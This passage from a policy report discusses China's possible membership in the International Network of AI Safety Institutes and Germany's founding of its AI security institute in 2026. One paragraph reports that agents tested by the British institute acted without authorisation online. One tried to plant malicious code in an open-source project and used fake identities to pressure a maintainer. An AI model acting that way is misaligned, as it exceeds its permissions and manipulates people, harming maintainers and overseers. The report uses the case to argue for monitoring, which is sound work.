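These two premises are not enough unless membership would also reduce the risks, which is less certain. The Network's institutes can already download and test open Chinese models without asking China. They cannot do this with unreleased models, but CnAISDA has no power to hand those over. The likely gain is shared methods. If Chinese and foreign teams measured dangerous abilities the same way, they could check each other's results, and Chinese companies might take a warning more seriously if Chinese testers had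 confirmed it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's use of Inspect suggests that Chinese testers are interested in common methods, but it also shows that methods can spread without membership.

### The case against, and the replies

Leakage is the most concrete worry. A good test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon contains expert knowledge about which steps are difficult, and a developer could use the test to train a model in the skill it measures. Singer and colleagues report that American policymakers fear accidentally improving dual-use capabilities, which have both civilian and military uses. CnAISDA's membership adds to the problem. In March 2025, the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign organisations, and CCID does military work.

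Making China only an observer, as the tiered plan of Adan and colleagues would allow, would limit what it can see. Chinese researchers could work on testing models in several languages or on a common vocabulary for reporting incidents, and stay out of tests for weapons and hacking. This would deal with most of the leakage problem, but it would also remove much of the benefit of including China. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the 2026 conference, judged that Chinese authorities would be more open to joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks than to proposals about loss of control. China might therefore cooperate most readily on some of the subjects that are most sensitive to share.

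Critics also doubt that CnAISDA speaks for the state, since it is not clearly one of the "government mandated offices" in the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Sheehan says more generally that the Chinese experts best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power, while those with power often lack the experience or the wish to talk. Supporters can answer that the Network compares test methods and does not negotiate treaties, so technical skill matters more than authority. Elmgren and Guest argued in 2024 that CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory could already speak with relative authority about Chinese safety evaluations. That answer works for exchanging methods but not for anything that depends on a promise, such as keeping shared material confidential, because it is unclear whether anyone at CnAISDA could bind Chinese ministries or companies.

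Rivalry with the United States may matter more than either of these objections. If the Network decides by consensus, the American government alone could keep China out. Some sceptics also fear that cooperation would make Chinese censorship look respectable by presenting it as safety. But Graylin points to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to avoid dangerous encounters while remaining adversaries. Former American officials also think that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Both are good reasons to talk to China, but the two governments can do that without the Network.

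Observer status for CnAISDA is easier to defend than full membership. It would give the Network's institutes regular contact with Chinese testers without requiring the institutes to share their most sensitive work or treat CnAISDA as a government office. China might well refuse, since a lower rank would bring some of the embarrassment it seems to have feared in 2024.

The American and Chinese governments have set up a dialogue outside the Network on AI risks and benefits. They agreed to the dialogue and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents during Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026, and planned the next round for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Earlier that year, Sheehan named ministries, the NDRC and the internet regulator, but not CnAISDA, as the best Chinese counterparts for such talks.

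## Germany's institute of 2026, Italy and other late plans

Germany signed the Seoul Statement of Intent in May 2024 but did not decide to found an institute until 8 June 2026. AISI Deutschland, also called DE-AISI, began work in Berlin on 31 August 2026. For now it relies on two existing federal agencies, and the government has not settled the institute's budget, legal form or eventual size.

### Two years without an institute

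No German government seems to have explained the delay. Domestic politics probably caused part of it. Chancellor Olaf Scholz's coalition collapsed in November 2024, two weeks before the Network's launch, and Friedrich Merz's government took office in May 2025. But Germany was already missing from the list of members in September 2024, and Merz's government took another 13 months to decide.

In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* ("Why Germany needs an AI security institute", 2025), Philip Fox and Anton Leicht of the German think tank Kira Center blamed Germany's delay on a lack of interest. They wrote that German politicians called AI a "key technology" but did not take its importance for national security seriously. German AI researchers had also published an open letter calling for an institute and complaining that the country had no coordinated approach.

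Fox and Leicht mainly argued that a country that cannot assess frontier models itself depends on the American and British institutes to share what they learn in time. They doubted that this would happen, especially where a finding mainly concerned the other country's own interests. They cited a report from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, that proposed a coalition of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, without Germany. Even if an ally were willing to share information, the German government would need someone who could judge it and act on it.

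Fox and Leicht did not think the EU AI Office could fill the gap, because it has no mandate for national security. Pralle and colleagues add that the EU AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market, not on a single member state, so a danger specific to Germany might get little attention in Brussels. The office is also a regulator, and Fox and Leicht expected companies to work more openly with a body that only gave advice. They wanted an institute with at most three tasks: spotting new trends early, advising the government on AI and national security, and doing technical research on threats.

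This is a good argument for having experts in the German government, but an institute might not end the dependence, because allies could still withhold their findings and developers their models.

Germany also had an agency that did some of this work, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The BSI had led the government's efforts on AI security, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026), and took part in an international meeting on AI safety standards in Seoul in December 2025. (The Network met in San Diego that month, so this was probably a separate event.) Expanding the BSI's AI team might have been quicker and cheaper than creating a new institute, and the government partly did this by building the institute around the BSI. But the BSI specialises in cybersecurity, and frontier models may also escape human control or help people make biological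 weapons.

### Mythos and the June decision

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had warned that its new model, Claude Mythos, could find vulnerabilities in operating systems, and had delayed the model's release. This led to a public debate in Germany about attacks on the financial system, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). The German government had no access to the model at first, although the BSI was in contact with Anthropic.

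The British institute tested Mythos models before their release, but the EU had less success in getting access. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* found no official confirmation that Anthropic or OpenAI had given the EU access for cybersecurity tests, though Bloomberg had reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency would receive Mythos. Fox and Leicht had feared something close to this a year earlier. Bitkom, Germany's main digital industry association, also cited Mythos when it called for an institute. Its position paper, *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, concluded that the government lacked a sufficiently detailed picture of frontier models and their effects.

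Germany's National Security Council approved the institute on 8 June 2026. Merz chairs the council, which his coalition created in 2025. The institute is meant to pool the capacity to analyse modern models and their risks, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, wanted world-class experts who could quickly test models such as Mythos, and used the British institute as his example.

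Mythos seems to have made a German institute more urgent, but the idea was older. Researchers had proposed a design for one in October 2025, and Fox and Leicht had made their case before that. An institute founded in early 2026 would probably not have got the model anyway. The British institute had been building its staff and reputation since 2023.

### Two agencies and no known head

The institute opened on 31 August without a photo call or much ceremony, as dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) noted. In its first phase it is a "virtual" institute that uses the existing capacity of the BSI and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), the regulator for energy and telecommunications networks. heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026) calls these two agencies its nucleus. A ministry spokesperson had said in early August that the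 nucleus was already working.

The BSI covers "security", meaning protection against cyberattacks, while the BNetzA covers "safety", which includes keeping models from becoming a danger to people. Together they study what leading models can do in cyberattacks and, increasingly, how people might lose control of powerful systems, according to *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), a report on the business promotion site invest-in.berlin. The government says the institute is not a regulator.

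The government does not seem to have named a head. Wildberger and the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, share responsibility for the institute. Under them, Claudia Plattner has been president of the BSI since 2023, and Klaus Müller has been president of the BNetzA since 2022. A Berlin conference held a panel on building the institute in September. The German panellists were the BNetzA's vice-president, Daniela Brönstrup, and a BSI department head, Luise Kranich, according to the programme for AI & Data Summit's *Building a German AI Security Institute* (2026).

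Bitkom had instead recommended that the government first hire a technical leader with an international reputation, who would then choose the founding team. Its model was the British institute, which recruited leading researchers within eleven weeks, with personal help from the prime minister. Germany's approach got work started sooner, but researchers deciding whether to join do not yet know who they would be working for.

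In October 2026 the German government told parliament that it had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or finances and would build it up step by step, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), a notice from the parliament's press service. In July it had said that it could not yet give details of the long-term legal structure. When the institute launched, the two ministries did not answer a question about its posts and budget, according to famesystems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026), an article on a company website.

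The government chose Berlin for the first phase to keep the institute close to the ministries it advises, but the location for the second phase is not settled. Saarland, which had offered to help with the rent, still hopes to host the second phase in Saarbrücken, and Bavaria had campaigned for Munich. Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin for both phases because much of the work will be briefing ministries at short notice, sometimes with classified material.

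### Why developers might refuse access

Like the other institutes, the German one will need developers' permission to test unreleased models. A developer that agrees gives outsiders confidential information about its product's weaknesses. In Germany, some of those outsiders work for agencies that can enforce the law. The BNetzA is central to national enforcement of the EU AI Act, and the BSI has its own powers in information security.

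Pralle and colleagues explain how this could discourage developers from sharing models with the institute. If a company lets the institute test a model and the testers find a serious flaw, the BNetzA could use that information to ask the European Commission to act against the company under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It could do so if it needed the Commission's help with its own market supervision.

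The BSI has said that the institute will not do any regulatory work or market surveillance. This helps, but it does not restrict what the agencies behind the institute may do with its findings. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute might give the BSI and the BNetzA only general findings about frontier risks, and nothing confidential about a particular developer. That seems difficult while the two agencies themselves make up the institute. It would be easier in the second phase, if the institute has its own staff by then.

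Legal separation may still not be enough to secure access to models. The British institute has no regulatory powers, yet Pralle and colleagues refer to recent reports that it too has had trouble getting models before release. Bitkom thinks developers cooperate with the British because they benefit from the institute's expertise. If that is right, a German institute with mediocre testers would get little access even with complete legal separation. The Decoder also points to a political obstacle, the leading developers' close ties to their home governments in Washington and Beijing, which German company law cannot change.

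Martin Wählisch worries about the opposite problem, that an institute too far from the regulators might find a danger and be unable to act on it. The British institute cannot make a company improve its safeguards or delay a release, and it may hesitate to criticise a company whose next model it wants to test. Companies can mention a government test in their reports without disclosing what the testers found. Wählisch wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand a correction, when the institute must involve the BSI, the BNetzA or the EU AI Office, and when to inform the public.

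These two demands conflict, because the more reliably findings reach an enforcer, the more reason a developer has to keep its model away from the institute. A compromise would keep developers' information confidential by default, with a narrow exception for serious and imminent danger. If the government published the exception beforehand, developers would know what they were agreeing to. Some might still refuse access, but it would be hard to defend a rule that hid serious dangers from every authority.

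Developers also have to trust the institute's own security. Wählisch points to tests in July 2026 in which AI agents that the British institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. Wählisch recommends strict limits on outside access, continuous monitoring and independent review of serious incidents, all of which Germany could set up before it tests a dangerous model.

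### A company, higher pay and more money

The main proposals for the permanent institute would deal with different parts of the problem:

| Proposal | What it would solve | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government | Separates the institute from the BSI and the BNetzA, and allows faster decisions | Whether the agencies can still see developers' information |
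| Pay above civil-service scales | Helps the institute compete with AI companies for researchers | Whether good researchers want to work there |
| 60 to 75 million euros a year | Pays for salaries, computing power and secure test facilities | Whether developers will provide models to test |
| Permission to carry money over into the next year | Lets the institute change its research plans as models change | The size of the budget |

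Fox and Leicht, Bitkom, and Pralle and colleagues all favour making the institute a company. They cite as a precedent SPRIND, a federally owned company that funds high-risk innovation. Federally funded bodies in Germany normally may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. A 2023 law lets SPRIND make its own exceptions where it has compelling reasons, and carry over and reassign up to 30% of its yearly federal funding. The institute would need a similar law, because registering as a company would not by itself bring these freedoms. As sole owner, the government would still appoint the director and could issue instructions, which would limit the company's independence.

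The proposed budgets follow the British example. In 2025, Fox and Leicht suggested about 60 million euros a year. Bitkom later asked for at least 100 million euros in total for the first two years and at least 75 million a year after that. The British institute now has £66 million a year and, by Bitkom's count, more than 250 employees. Bitkom also wants the government to release the money in stages, as the institute hires outstanding people. This seems wise, since an institute with a large budget and few experts could easily waste money.

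Bitkom's members include nearly all the big international technology companies, which have an obvious interest in an institute that cannot regulate them, so Bitkom is not a neutral adviser. But Fox and Leicht also wanted an institute without regulatory powers, because they thought it would learn more.

### How broad should the mandate be?

The proposals differ more on what the institute should study. Bitkom wants it to work only on large threats from frontier models, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Wählisch reports that researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) would add privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in areas such as employment, health care and policing.

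CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* describes a concept by researchers from the DFKI and other institutions. One of them, Kevin Baum, wants a shared structure that connects research with standards bodies, industry, AI developers and the authorities, rather than another separate centre.

The German Security Council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, but the digital ministry has since announced that the institute will cover more subjects in its second phase. It will also study the opportunities of AI and share security findings with businesses and civil society.

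A broad mandate would cover harms that people already experience, such as unfair decisions about jobs or medical care. It would also make it harder for the institute to get access to models, because developers would worry that their research partner might become more like a regulator. Existing expertise also favours a narrow start, because other German authorities already deal with employment, consumer and data protection law, while few people in the German government can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

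A narrow mandate can cover more than chatbots and other general-purpose models. Pralle and colleagues would include specialised models with comparable risks. For example, a model trained on genetic sequences could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

### Germany's path into the Network

Germany has made joint statements about the institute with Britain and with France. Pralle and colleagues take these statements as a sign that the institute should become part of the "growing international network" of safety and security institutes. German agencies already exchange technical information with their British and French counterparts and with the EU AI Office.

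There is no public sign that Germany has joined the Network, which still had ten members in November 2026, after the institute had opened.

Germany seems to have a good chance of joining the Network. It now fits the Network's loose description of its members, France already has a seat alongside the EU AI Office, and Britain, the Network's coordinator, made one of the joint statements. One possible objection, which nobody seems to have raised in public, is that a German seat would give the EU and its member states three places out of eleven.

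Membership would let German testers work with more experienced teams, though it would not solve the access problem. Germany would probably benefit more once it had technical staff to send, but the October answer to parliament gives no date for that.

### Italy and other countries

If Germany joined the Network, Italy would be the only Seoul signatory without its own seat. In July 2026, Italy's only link to the Network was still the EU AI Office.

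Italy's AI law of September 2025 divided the national duties under the EU AI Act between the Agency for Digital Italy and the National Cybersecurity Agency. Those duties are largely regulatory, so if Italy built an institute around either agency, as Germany did with the BSI and the BNetzA, developers might have the same reasons to withhold their models from it.

Countries outside the Network besides India, China and Germany may also have such a body. A government can give the work to an existing agency without calling it an AI safety institute, as Germany did with the BSI before 2026.
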